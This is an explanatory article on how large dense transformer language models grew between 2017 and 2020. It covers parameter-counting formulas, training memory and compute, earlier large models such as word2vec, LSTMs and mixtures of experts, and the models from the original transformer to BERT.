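# The growth of dense transformer language models from 2017 to 2020

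## How parameters are counted and what counts as a record

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. People usually measure its size by counting its parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Between June 2017 and May 2020, the largest language models of one type, the dense transformer, grew more than 800-fold, from about 0.2 billion parameters to 175 billion. The usual account starts with Google's original transformer, a translation system, and continues through OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG to OpenAI's GPT-3.

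The figures in that account come from the companies' own papers and posts. The companies do not all count parameters in the same way, and whether a model was "the largest" often depends on which models it is compared with. The number of layers and their width determine most of a model's parameter count.

### The transformer layer

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, expresses the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. A model that supplies these probabilities can calculate how probable a text is. It can also write text by choosing a likely next token, appending it and predicting again. Researchers also use the term "language model" for models such as Google's BERT, which fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides.

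In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer as a stack of near-identical layers. Before the first layer, an embedding table turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer takes in one such list per token and uses two blocks to produce a new list of the same length for each token.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's list, each of them also a list. It multiplies the token's query with the other tokens' keys to get scores, converts these to weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and a final matrix combines their results into a list of length d. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. One matrix lengthens the list from d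 numbers to d_ff, the block sets negative entries to zero, and a second matrix returns the list to length d.

### Counting the weights

Almost all the parameters are entries in these matrices, and a matrix that turns a numbers into b numbers has a × b entries. The attention block has four: three that produce the queries, keys and values, and one that merges the heads. Each connects a list of length d with one of length (heads × head size). So a layer has

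- 4 × d × (heads × head size) attention weights, and
- 2 × d × d_ff feed-forward weights.

In the usual shape, heads × head size equals d, and d_ff is four times d. The layer then has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, two thirds of them in the feed-forward block. The smaller of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues trained has a width of 512, eight heads of size 64 and a d_ff of 2,048, which makes 3.1 million weights in a layer. For a model with L layers and a vocabulary of V tokens, the total N is about

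N ≈ 12Ld² + Vd.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the first term as its measure of model size. This term grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width. The second term counts the parameters in the embedding table, which appears only once because transformers commonly use the same table to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next one.

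The original transformer had an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Each decoder layer has a second attention block, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. This block adds 4d² parameters, for a total of 16d² per decoder layer.

Some models depart from the usual shape. Google's six-billion-parameter translation model, described in *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), has a width of only 1,024 but a d_ff of 16,384. Its feed-forward weights alone come to 33.6 million per layer, while 12d² gives 12.6 million for the whole layer, so its parameters have to be counted with the longer formula.

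GPT-2 is a decoder with no encoder to attend to, so it has the plain two-block layer. Radford and colleagues report that its largest version has 48 layers, a width of 1,600, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a context of 1,024 tokens, which is the longest text it can take in.

| Part of GPT-2 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 48 × 4 × 1,600² | 491,520,000 |
| Feed-forward | 48 × 8 × 1,600² | 983,040,000 |
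| Embedding table | 50,257 × 1,600 | 80,411,200 |
| Position table | 1,024 × 1,600 | 1,638,400 |
| Biases and normalization | 48 × 13 × 1,600 + 2 × 1,600 | 1,001,600 |
| Total | | 1,557,611,200 |

The short formula covers the first three rows and gives 1.555 billion. It omits the last two rows, which count a learned vector for each position in the context and the layers' biases and scaling constants. These terms make up less than 0.2% of this model and about 0.7% of the smallest GPT-2, which *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* puts at exactly 124,439,808 parameters.

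The same arithmetic can be used to check later announcements. Excluding the embedding table, it gives 8.2 billion parameters for Nvidia's Megatron-LM (72 layers of width 3,072), 17.0 billion for Turing-NLG (78 layers of width 4,256), and 174 billion for GPT-3 (96 layers of width 12,288).

### Why published counts differ

The GPT-2 paper lists four models of 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. By August 2019 OpenAI was giving 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million for the same models, and in the notes to its GPT-2 code it attributed the earlier counts to "an error" without specifying it. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to model width, from 7 million at a width of 768 to 16 million at 1,600. OpenAI may have counted a vocabulary table about 10,000 entries too short; this is a guess, but it fits all four sizes. Most people kept writing "1.5 billion", though the corrected count rounds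 to 1.6 billion.

Deliberately leaving out the embedding table creates a bigger gap. Kaplan and colleagues excluded it and the position table because the relation between size and performance was much cleaner without them. By their definition GPT-2 has 1.47 billion parameters, about 5% fewer than the full count. The smallest GPT-2 drops from 124 million to 85 million, nearly a third. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022, known as Chinchilla) counted everything, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, so the two studies' figures for small models are not directly comparable. The choice matters little for record-size models, because the number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width, while the number in the embedding table grows only in proportion to it.

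Some differences in parameter counts come only from engineering choices. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) padded GPT-2's vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 51,200 so that it would divide evenly across eight processors. As a result, about 2.9 million of their largest model's 8.3 billion parameters correspond to no token.

### Memory per parameter

Training takes much more memory than the weights alone. Each step computes a gradient for every parameter, which indicates the direction to change it and how much the change would improve the predictions. A procedure called an optimizer then turns the gradients into updates. Adam, the most common optimizer, stores two running averages per parameter. Large models of the period were also trained in mixed precision, which used 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic to increase speed and kept a 32-bit copy of each weight so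 that small updates would not be lost to rounding.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes of training memory per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. GPT-2's 16-bit weights fit in 3 GB, but training the model takes at least 24 GB.

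Training also stores activations, the intermediate results it needs to compute the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for GPT-2 when training on 32 texts of about a thousand tokens at a time. Discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed cuts this to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. A temporary 32-bit buffer for the gradients can take another 6 GB. With the memory already counted, the total is 38 GB, more than the 32 GB on Nvidia's V100, the large data-center processor of 2019.

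Dividing 32 GB by 16 bytes per parameter gives a ceiling of 2 billion parameters, which nobody reached in practice because activations and buffers also take up memory. Shoeybi and colleagues fitted 1.2 billion on one V100. Microsoft's February 2020 post announcing Turing-NLG gives the limit as 1.3 billion, and Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at 1.4 billion. Adding processors did not by itself raise this limit, because data parallelism, the simplest way to use them, puts a full copy of the model on each one and divides only the text.

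An optimizer that used less memory could raise the limit somewhat. Huang and colleagues needed 12 bytes per parameter with RMSProp, and Kaplan and colleagues switched from Adam to Adafactor for their models above a billion parameters. But a saving of that size allows a model perhaps a third larger. Going from 1.3 billion parameters to 8 or 17 billion required splitting one model across several processors.

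### Training compute

The other constraint is arithmetic. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, count it this way: to process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Computing the gradients costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

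A model of GPT-2's size that trains on 10 billion tokens therefore needs about 9.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take a little over a day. Under the same rule, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on with a fixed number of operations.

The rule ignores the computation used to compare queries with keys, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that this is the only sizable error. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted computation adds about 5% for GPT-2, and less for wider models with the same context length. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a more careful count raised the total for one very large run by 9%, from 5.76 × 10²³ operations to 6.3 × 10²³. Errors of this size don't matter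 when comparing models that differ tenfold.

Models with both an encoder and a decoder are an exception. Each token passes through only one of the halves, so Brown and colleagues treat half the parameters as active. On that basis, T5, with 11 billion parameters, requires about 33 billion operations per training token, while Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion, requires about 50 billion. T5 therefore ranks above Megatron-LM by parameters but below it by computation per token.

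### Which models count

The record size at a given date is the largest parameter count of any dense transformer language model trained and reported by then. Each of these conditions excludes a model that could otherwise compete for the record.

A dense model uses all its layer weights for every token it processes, though it looks up only one row of its embedding table per token. A sparse model uses only some of its layer weights for each token. The best-known sparse design is the mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few for each token. Adding experts raises the parameter count with hardly any extra arithmetic. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) used this design to reach 137 billion parameters months before the transformer was introduced. Because each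 parameter in such a model adds much less computation than one in a dense model, a single list of both types by parameter count would mostly show which models used experts.

Translation models are harder to classify. They also predict text token by token, but are given a source sentence to translate. The series has to start with one because the first transformer was a translation model. After that, the record includes only models of general text, whether they read left to right or fill in blanks, and large translation models should be listed separately. The drawback is that this excludes the six-billion-parameter model of Huang and colleagues, a fully trained dense transformer four times the size of GPT-2. Brown and colleagues leave it out of their list of earlier sizes, which goes from 1.5 billion to 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters.

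"Trained" excludes tests of whether a model fits in memory, such as the 83.9-billion-parameter transformer in the same GPipe paper. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran models of 170 billion parameters, within 3% of GPT-3's size, to measure speed. They also calculated that a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 processors, but that training such a model could take more than a year.

This section dates each model by its first public report, because the question is what people were able to build. Using release dates would change the list of records. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model until 5 November, the date given in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model by August, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger language models had come out in the meantime.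 GPT-2 was announced about six months before Nvidia's model but released about three months after it, so it could never have held a record by release date. Turing-NLG would not count at all, because Microsoft offered only a private demo to a small group of academics.

Claims about record model size can depend on whether sparse models are counted. Microsoft called Turing-NLG "the largest model ever published at 17 billion parameters", which was true only among dense language models. A sparse model from 2017 was eight times as large. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as ten times the size of "any previous non-sparse language model", but it was only 28% larger than the 2017 sparse model.

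## Language model sizes before the transformer

The larger of the two original transformers had about 0.2 billion parameters. Several earlier language models were larger, a few more than a hundred times larger. Most of their parameters were entries in tables of words or phrases, or belonged to expert subnetworks, and the systems used only a few of them at a time. How much of the growth after 2017 was catching up with these earlier models therefore depends on what counts as a parameter.

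### Phrase tables and word-sequence tables

Before neural machine translation, systems relied on tables of phrases extracted from existing translations. *A Hierarchical Phrase-Based Model for Statistical Machine Translation* (Chiang, 2005) introduced a Chinese-to-English system, later known as Hiero, whose phrases could contain gaps. One of its rules translates "X zhiyi" as "one of X", for any X. Chiang extracted 24 million rules from about 16 million words of parallel text.

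Each ordinary rule in Hiero has four estimated scores: the probability of the English side given the Chinese side, the reverse probability, and two measures of how well the individual words match. The rules have about 96 million scores in total. Chiang calculated them from counts and word alignments in the training text, and tuned only eight weights, which set how much each kind of score matters. Hiero's size could be given as 8 weights, 24 million rules or 96 million scores.

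Translation systems used n-gram language models to pick out fluent English. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The model stores how often each sequence occurs in a large body of text and predicts the next word from the few words before it. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models with up to 300 billion n-grams on up to 2 trillion tokens. Counting one number per n-gram, the largest was bigger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The number of n-grams mostly reflects the amount of training text, since every new sequence adds an entry. Predicting a word takes only a few lookups.

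### Word vectors

Word2vec, which Google released in 2013, replaced counts with learned numbers. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) gave each word two vectors (lists of numbers), one for when it is the input and one for when it is the word to predict. Training adjusts the vectors so that a word's input vector helps predict the words near it. Word2vec is a language model only in a loose sense, because it ignores word order and was designed to produce useful vectors.

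Word2vec stores its word vectors in two tables. With a vocabulary of 692,000 words and vectors of length 300, the tables hold 415 million parameters, but each training step uses very few of them. In one variant, a step raises the score of a word's true neighbor and lowers the scores of, say, five randomly chosen words, which involves seven vectors, or 2,100 numbers. Training requires no large matrix multiplications, so a single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

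Google published a larger set of vectors, which its *word2vec* page describes as covering 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers each, or 900 million in total. Training them would have required a second table of about the same size. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) lists a version of word2vec with around 10 billion parameters. In its dataset of 238 notable systems, the size of language models jumped about tenfold around four times, with Hiero, word2vec, GPT-3 and IBM's Watson. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same project, attributes the historically large size of language models to systems like Hiero and word2vec, whose parameter counts grow with the vocabulary.

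### Recurrent networks

The main neural language models before the transformer were recurrent networks. These read text one word at a time, updating a list of numbers called the state. The long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent design with learned gates that control what is kept in the state and what is dropped.

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, gave researchers a common test for such models: about 0.8 billion words of news text in shuffled sentences, with a vocabulary of 793,471 words. The score is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next,

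perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 30 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 30 equally likely words.

An n-gram model with 1.76 billion parameters had a perplexity of 67.6. The best single model that Chelba and colleagues trained, which combined a recurrent network with a table of word-sequence features, had 20 billion parameters and a perplexity of 51.3. They believed it was the largest recurrent language model anyone had reported. As they lengthened the recurrent state from 256 to 512 to 1,024, perplexity fell from 58.3 to 54.5 to 51.3, but the parameter count stayed at about 20 billion because almost all the parameters were in the table.

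Three years later, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported much better results with far fewer parameters. In the table below, "units" is the length of an LSTM's internal state, and "width" is the length of the shorter vector it passes on.

| Model | Total parameters | In recurrent layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 512 units, width 512 | 0.82 billion | 2.4 million | 54.1 |
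| 1 layer, 1,024 units, width 512 | 0.82 billion | 4.7 million | 48.2 |
| 1 layer, 2,048 units, width 512 | 0.83 billion | 9.4 million | 43.7 |
| 1 layer, 8,192 units, width 2,048 | 3.3 billion | 151 million | 32.2 |
| 2 layers, 8,192 units, width 1,024 | 1.8 billion | 151 million | 30.6 |
| The same, reading words as characters | 1.04 billion | 151 million | 30.0 |

The two middle columns differ by the parameters in the word tables. These models use one table to convert input words to vectors and another to score candidates for the next word. At a width of 1,024, each table has 793,471 × 1,024 entries, or 813 million, so the two make up about 90% of the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

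Among these models, total size is a poor guide to quality. In the first three rows, the recurrent layer grows fourfold and perplexity drops by ten points, but the total changes by only about 1%. The largest model, with 3.3 billion parameters, does worse than the one with 1.8 billion. By the standard formula for this kind of LSTM, the two have the same number of recurrent weights, and the extra 1.5 billion parameters come from wider tables. For their best single model, Jozefowicz and colleagues replaced the input table with a small network that builds each word's vector from its spelling. This network has 72 million weights, compared with about 820 million in the table, and perplexity improved slightly.

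"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" (2016) also replaced the output table with a network that works from each word's spelling, but this made the model's predictions worse. A model with both the input and output tables replaced had only 0.29 billion parameters and a perplexity of 39.8. Adding a short correction vector for each word lowered the perplexity to 35.8 and raised the size to 0.39 billion parameters. A network that works only from spelling has trouble telling apart words that look alike but mean different things, so the output table had held some information that the network couldn't get from spelling.

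### Mixtures of experts

Shazeer and colleagues placed their mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. For each word, the gating network

1. gives every expert a score and adds some random noise,
2. keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest, and
3. converts the k scores into weights that add up to one.

The layer then runs only the k chosen experts and adds up their outputs using these weights. In the largest model, scoring all 131,072 experts for every word would itself have taken a lot of computation, so the gating first picks two of 256 groups and then two of the 512 experts in each chosen group.

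Each expert in the largest model expands a list of 512 numbers to 1,024 and then reduces it back to 512, which requires 2 × 512 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. The model's 131,072 experts therefore have 137 billion weights in total. Each word passes through four experts, which takes about 4 million multiply-and-add operations, and the two LSTM layers add another 4 million. With the gating included, the model uses 9.7 million operations per word, not counting its word tables. A comparable network with no extra experts uses 8.4 million.

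On its own, the gating tends to converge on the same few experts, which then get more training and are selected even more often. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest one received almost 18 times the average load. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use, which cut the busiest expert's load to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the average in most settings and lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6.

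The best model in "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) had 6.0 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 28.0 on the One Billion Word benchmark after ten passes through the data. An earlier LSTM with 1.8 billion parameters, which needs slightly more computation per word, had reached 34.7 after ten passes and 30.6 at the end of its training.

The 137-billion-parameter model came from a separate experiment on 100 billion words of Google's news text, so its perplexity cannot be compared with the benchmark scores. On this text, an LSTM network with about the same computation per word had a perplexity of 47.0. Adding experts brought perplexity down to 28.9 at 68.9 billion parameters. The largest model, at 137 billion, did slightly worse, at 29.2, and Shazeer and colleagues suggested that it might have been too sparse. An n-gram model with 76 billion parameters, more than the best mixture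 of experts had, reached a much higher perplexity of 45.3.

### Do embedding and expert parameters count?

The usual objection to ranking word2vec and mixture-of-experts models alongside dense transformers by size is that they use few of their parameters for any one input, such as one row of an embedding table or four experts out of 131,072. Villalobos and colleagues accordingly treat word2vec as an outlier in their trend for the years before 2018 and exclude mixture-of-experts models from one comparison of size and training compute. Epoch AI warns that model size is "hardly comparable across domains or even architectures". Papers on mixtures of experts now commonly report both total parameters and the active parameters used for a given input, as *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) does.

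The objection is right about computation. GPT-3 does roughly 18,000 times as much arithmetic per token in its layers as the 2017 mixture of experts, though the two are close in total size. Some theory also supports counting only active parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones when size is measured in active parameters, with an added term for the overhead of choosing experts.

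The objection is weaker for output tables, because a model has to score every candidate to give the next word a probability, and that uses every row. Jozefowicz and colleagues avoided most of this work during training by scoring each correct word against a shared sample of 8,192 others, but not when measuring perplexity. The output table holds about 820 million of the 1.04 billion parameters in their best model, so the model uses most of its parameters for every prediction, even though each row represents only one word.

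Inactive parameters can still improve a model. Shazeer and colleagues cut perplexity by 39% by adding experts while holding computation almost constant. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters a table of vectors for short word sequences, a descendant of the n-gram table. Prediction kept improving as the table grew to about 13 billion parameters, with no added computation. A second experiment held both total and active parameters fixed and moved capacity from experts to the table. Moving 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters gave the best results, and moving much more made the model worse, because a table cannot replace computation.

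Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion at a larger scale. Their model has 68.5 billion parameters, over 30 billion of them in embeddings, and uses about 3 billion at a time. It outperforms a model of the same total size with experts in place of the extra embeddings. But the advantage appears only once a model has many experts, and the researchers advise against putting more than half the parameters in embeddings.

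The value of a table entry relative to a dense weight is not fixed. In 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues removed about 750 million table entries without hurting performance, while in 2026 billions of added entries clearly helped. Total size is still the right measure of memory, because idle parameters have to be stored too. Shazeer and colleagues needed 128 processors for their largest model, and they had to change the optimizer to fit a billion parameters on each.

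### How much of the later growth was catching up

By total parameter count, the larger original transformer was about a ninth the size of a 1.8-billion-parameter LSTM from 2016. GPT-2, announced three years after that LSTM, was still slightly smaller than it. Among the transformers usually listed as the largest of their time, only GPT-3 is larger than a 20-billion-parameter system from 2013.

Excluding its word tables, the larger original transformer had 6 × 12d² + 6 × 16d², or 176 million, parameters in six encoder layers and six decoder layers with a width d of 1,024. The biggest LSTMs of 2016 had 151 million in their recurrent layers. The transformer did less computation per token, but by at most about a factor of two.

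Most of the transformers' apparent deficit in parameters comes from vocabulary. The LSTMs' embedding tables had a row for each of 793,471 whole words, while transformers usually split rare words into pieces and need only a few tens of thousands of rows. With the LSTMs' vocabulary, GPT-2's embedding table would have had 1.27 billion parameters instead of 80 million. Excluding embedding tables, parameter counts grew nearly a thousandfold from the original transformer to GPT-3, starting from about the size that recurrent networks had already reached.

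## From the original transformer to BERT, June 2017 to October 2018

Between June 2017 and October 2018, the largest dense transformer grew only from 213 million parameters to 533 million. The way people used the models changed more. Google designed the transformer for translation, but in 2018 OpenAI, and then Google, trained transformers on general text and adapted copies of one model to many tasks. This made a large model easier to justify.

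### The two original models

Vaswani and colleagues trained a "base" model with 65 million parameters and a "big" one with 213 million. The big model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, a width of 1,024 and a feed-forward width (d_ff) of 4,096. It uses one vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces and one embedding table for both English and German.

| Part of the big model | Calculation | Parameters |
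|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 6 × 12 × 1,024² | 75.5 million |
| Decoder layers | 6 × 16 × 1,024² | 100.7 million |
| Embedding table | 37,000 × 1,024 | 37.9 million |
| Total | | 214.0 million |

The result is within about 0.5% of the published count. The same calculation gives 63 million for the base model. Reimplementations in *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) have 62 million and 211 million parameters.

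Vaswani and colleagues trained both models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. The base model took 12 hours and the big one three and a half days. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. The big model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation and the base model 27.3, while the best earlier result was 26.4, from an ensemble of several models. The big model's English-to-French score is 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the body text. Both figures beat the best earlier single model, which scored 40.6, but only 41.8 beats the best earlier ensemble, which scored 41.3.

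The big model led the base model by 3.7 points for French (using the higher figure) and 1.1 for German, possibly because the French training set was eight times as large. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) trained their own versions of both models and found smaller gaps of 1.3 points for French and 0.7 for German.

Vaswani and colleagues also varied the size of the base model and tested each version on a separate set of English-German sentences. In the table, the encoder and decoder each have the listed number of layers, and perplexity is per word piece.

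| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 36 million | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 layers | 50 million | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| Base (6 layers) | 65 million | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 8 layers | 80 million | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Base with d_ff of 4,096 | 90 million | 4.75 | 26.2 |
| Base with width of 1,024 | 168 million | 4.66 | 26.0 |
| Big | 213 million | 4.33 | 26.4 |

"Attention Is All You Need" concluded that bigger models are better. Perplexity supports this in every row of the paper's model-size comparison, but BLEU is less consistent. Eight layers did worse than six, and the 90-million-parameter model beat the one with 168 million. The largest model had the best scores, but it also trained for three times as many steps as the others, so size alone may not explain its lead. It had more than three times as many parameters as the base model and scored only 0.6 BLEU points higher, which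 is a weak argument for training much larger translation models on this amount of data.

### Why the design could grow

A recurrent network updates its state one word at a time, so training on a text of n words takes n steps in sequence, and extra processors cannot reduce that number. The extra processors can work on other texts at the same time, but memory limits how many texts fit in a batch, especially long ones.

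Within a transformer layer, the output at one position doesn't depend on the output at any other. Training starts from a complete text, so each layer can process all the positions together in a few large matrix multiplications, and the model makes all its predictions in one pass. To keep the decoder from seeing the words it is supposed to predict, the model sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. After training, a transformer can still process all the positions of a given text together, but it has to generate new text one token at a time.

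Attention has the drawback of comparing every position with every other one. Its computation grows as n²d per layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the model's width, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs less computation when n is smaller than d, as it was for most sentences in translation. It also connects any two words directly, while a recurrent network has to carry information through all the words between them. Convolutional networks, which combine neighboring words, train in parallel too, but they need more layers to connect distant words.

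Chen and colleagues compared the training speed of a transformer with 375 million parameters and an improved recurrent network with 379 million. Per processor, the transformer handled 50 training examples a second and the recurrent network 30. The transformer also needed slightly more arithmetic for each example, so it did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second on the same hardware.

The recurrent network translated slightly better, scoring 28.5 to the transformer's 27.9 in German and 41.0 to 40.7 in French. For French, both took about five days to train, but the recurrent network used 32 processors and the transformer 16. At this size, the transformer's advantage was that it needed fewer processors to train, and this saving would matter more as models grew.

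### GPT-1 and the case for pretraining

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced the model now known as GPT-1 in June 2018. It is a decoder with 12 layers and a width of 768. The paper gives no parameter count, but the usual figure is 117 million. The layers have 84.9 million parameters and the table of 40,000 vocabulary entries has 30.7 million. The position table and biases bring the total to about 116 million. GPT-1 was little more than half the size of the big translation model, so it did not set a new size record.

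OpenAI's first parameter counts for GPT-2 were too low, possibly because OpenAI mistakenly used GPT-1's vocabulary size, which is about 10,000 entries smaller.

GPT-1 was trained in two stages:

1. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, which needed no labels.
2. In fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labeled examples of one task, usually for three passes.

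Tasks with several inputs required few changes to the model. To have it judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the researchers joined the two with a separator token and fed them in as a single text. For a choice among three answers, the new output layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, so nearly all of the fine-tuned model's weights start from their pretrained values.

The fine-tuned models set new best results on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems designed for a particular task. Across eight tasks, the transformer averaged 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without it. An LSTM that was also pretrained and fine-tuned averaged 69.1. Pretraining thus made more difference than the choice of a transformer over an LSTM, though the LSTM had only one layer and the two networks were not matched for size.

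This method made larger models easier to justify. Pretraining took a month on eight processors, or 240 processor-days, compared with 28 for the big translation model. But OpenAI pointed out in its announcement that this had to be done only once, and that releasing the model spared others from repeating it. The computation used to train a larger model could now benefit every task that people adapted it to. Larger models were also less likely to run short of training data, because unlabeled text is far more plentiful than labeled examples or translated sentences.

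OpenAI argued for scaling up because performance on the tasks had improved along with the language model's predictions, and it had used only one machine and about 5 GB of text. But the GPT-1 paper did not compare models of different sizes. Its closest evidence was that fine-tuning worked better when it started from more pretrained layers, with all 12 layers giving a gain of up to nine points on one task. This shows that the pretrained layers were useful, but not that a larger model would do better.

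### A 64-layer character model

Two months later, *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018) reported a much deeper transformer from Google. The model reads and predicts single characters and has 64 layers with a width of 512. The layers have 201 million parameters, and a separate set of position vectors for each layer adds 17 million. Extra prediction layers used only in training add another 17 million. The model has 235 million parameters in training and 219 million in use, slightly more than the original transformer.

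Networks of more than ten layers had at first trained slowly and performed poorly. Al-Rfou and colleagues solved this by giving the model more predictions to make during training. It had to predict the next character

- at every position in the text, and not just at the end,
- from the output of intermediate layers as well as the last one, and
- together with the character after it.

The results are in bits per character, the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity per character. The full model scored 1.06 on validation text from Wikipedia. It scored 1.16 without the predictions from intermediate layers and 2.48 without the predictions at every position. Training the best version took 175 hours on one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

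A 12-layer version with 41 million parameters in use scored 1.18 on the test text, and the 64-layer model scored 1.13. Both beat the previous best of 1.19, set by a recurrent network that kept adjusting its weights during the test. The larger model had more parameters than its training text had characters, and the researchers had to randomly switch off 55% of the values in parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing the text.

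A smaller model with a different design soon matched the large one. On a second Wikipedia test, the large model scored 1.06 and the small one 1.11. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) lists a score of 1.06 for a 41-million-parameter Transformer-XL. This design can also attend to stored results from earlier text, and its better use of context made up for a fivefold difference in size.

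### BERT's test of model size

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) provided the evidence about size that the GPT-1 paper lacked. BERT is an encoder with no decoder. In pretraining, it predicts 15% of the tokens in a text, most of which are blanked out, from the words on both sides. GPT-1 can use only the words to the left, which is a disadvantage when the task is to understand a complete sentence. BERT also learns to tell whether one passage follows another.

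The smaller BERT has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues chose its size to match GPT-1. Its layers have the same number of weights as GPT-1's, and its total is lower mostly because its vocabulary is about 10,000 entries smaller. The larger BERT has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 340 million parameters.

Both BERT models trained for four days on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, the smaller on 16 TPU chips and the larger on 64. To save time, the first 90% of training used sequences of only 128 tokens and the rest used 512, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Fine-tuning took much less computation, at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU for any of the results.

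Devlin and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes in the same way and fine-tuned each five times per task. The table shows their average accuracy on three tasks. The task in MNLI is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2 it is to determine whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same. MNLI has 392,000 training examples, SST-2 has 67,000 and MRPC has only about 3,600. The parameter counts come from the formula 12Ld² + Vd, with a vocabulary size V of 30,000, and are slightly below the published ones.

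| Layers | Width | Heads | Parameters | Perplexity | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 44 million | 5.84 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 66 million | 5.24 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 66 million | 4.68 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 108 million | 3.99 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 182 million | 3.54 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 |
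| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 333 million | 3.23 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in size, even on MRPC, which has only 3,600 training examples. This was surprising because a large network trained from scratch on so few examples would tend to memorize them. Earlier studies had found mixed results from enlarging pretrained models, but they had used the models' outputs as fixed inputs to another network. Devlin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning can benefit from a larger model because it adds so few untrained parameters.

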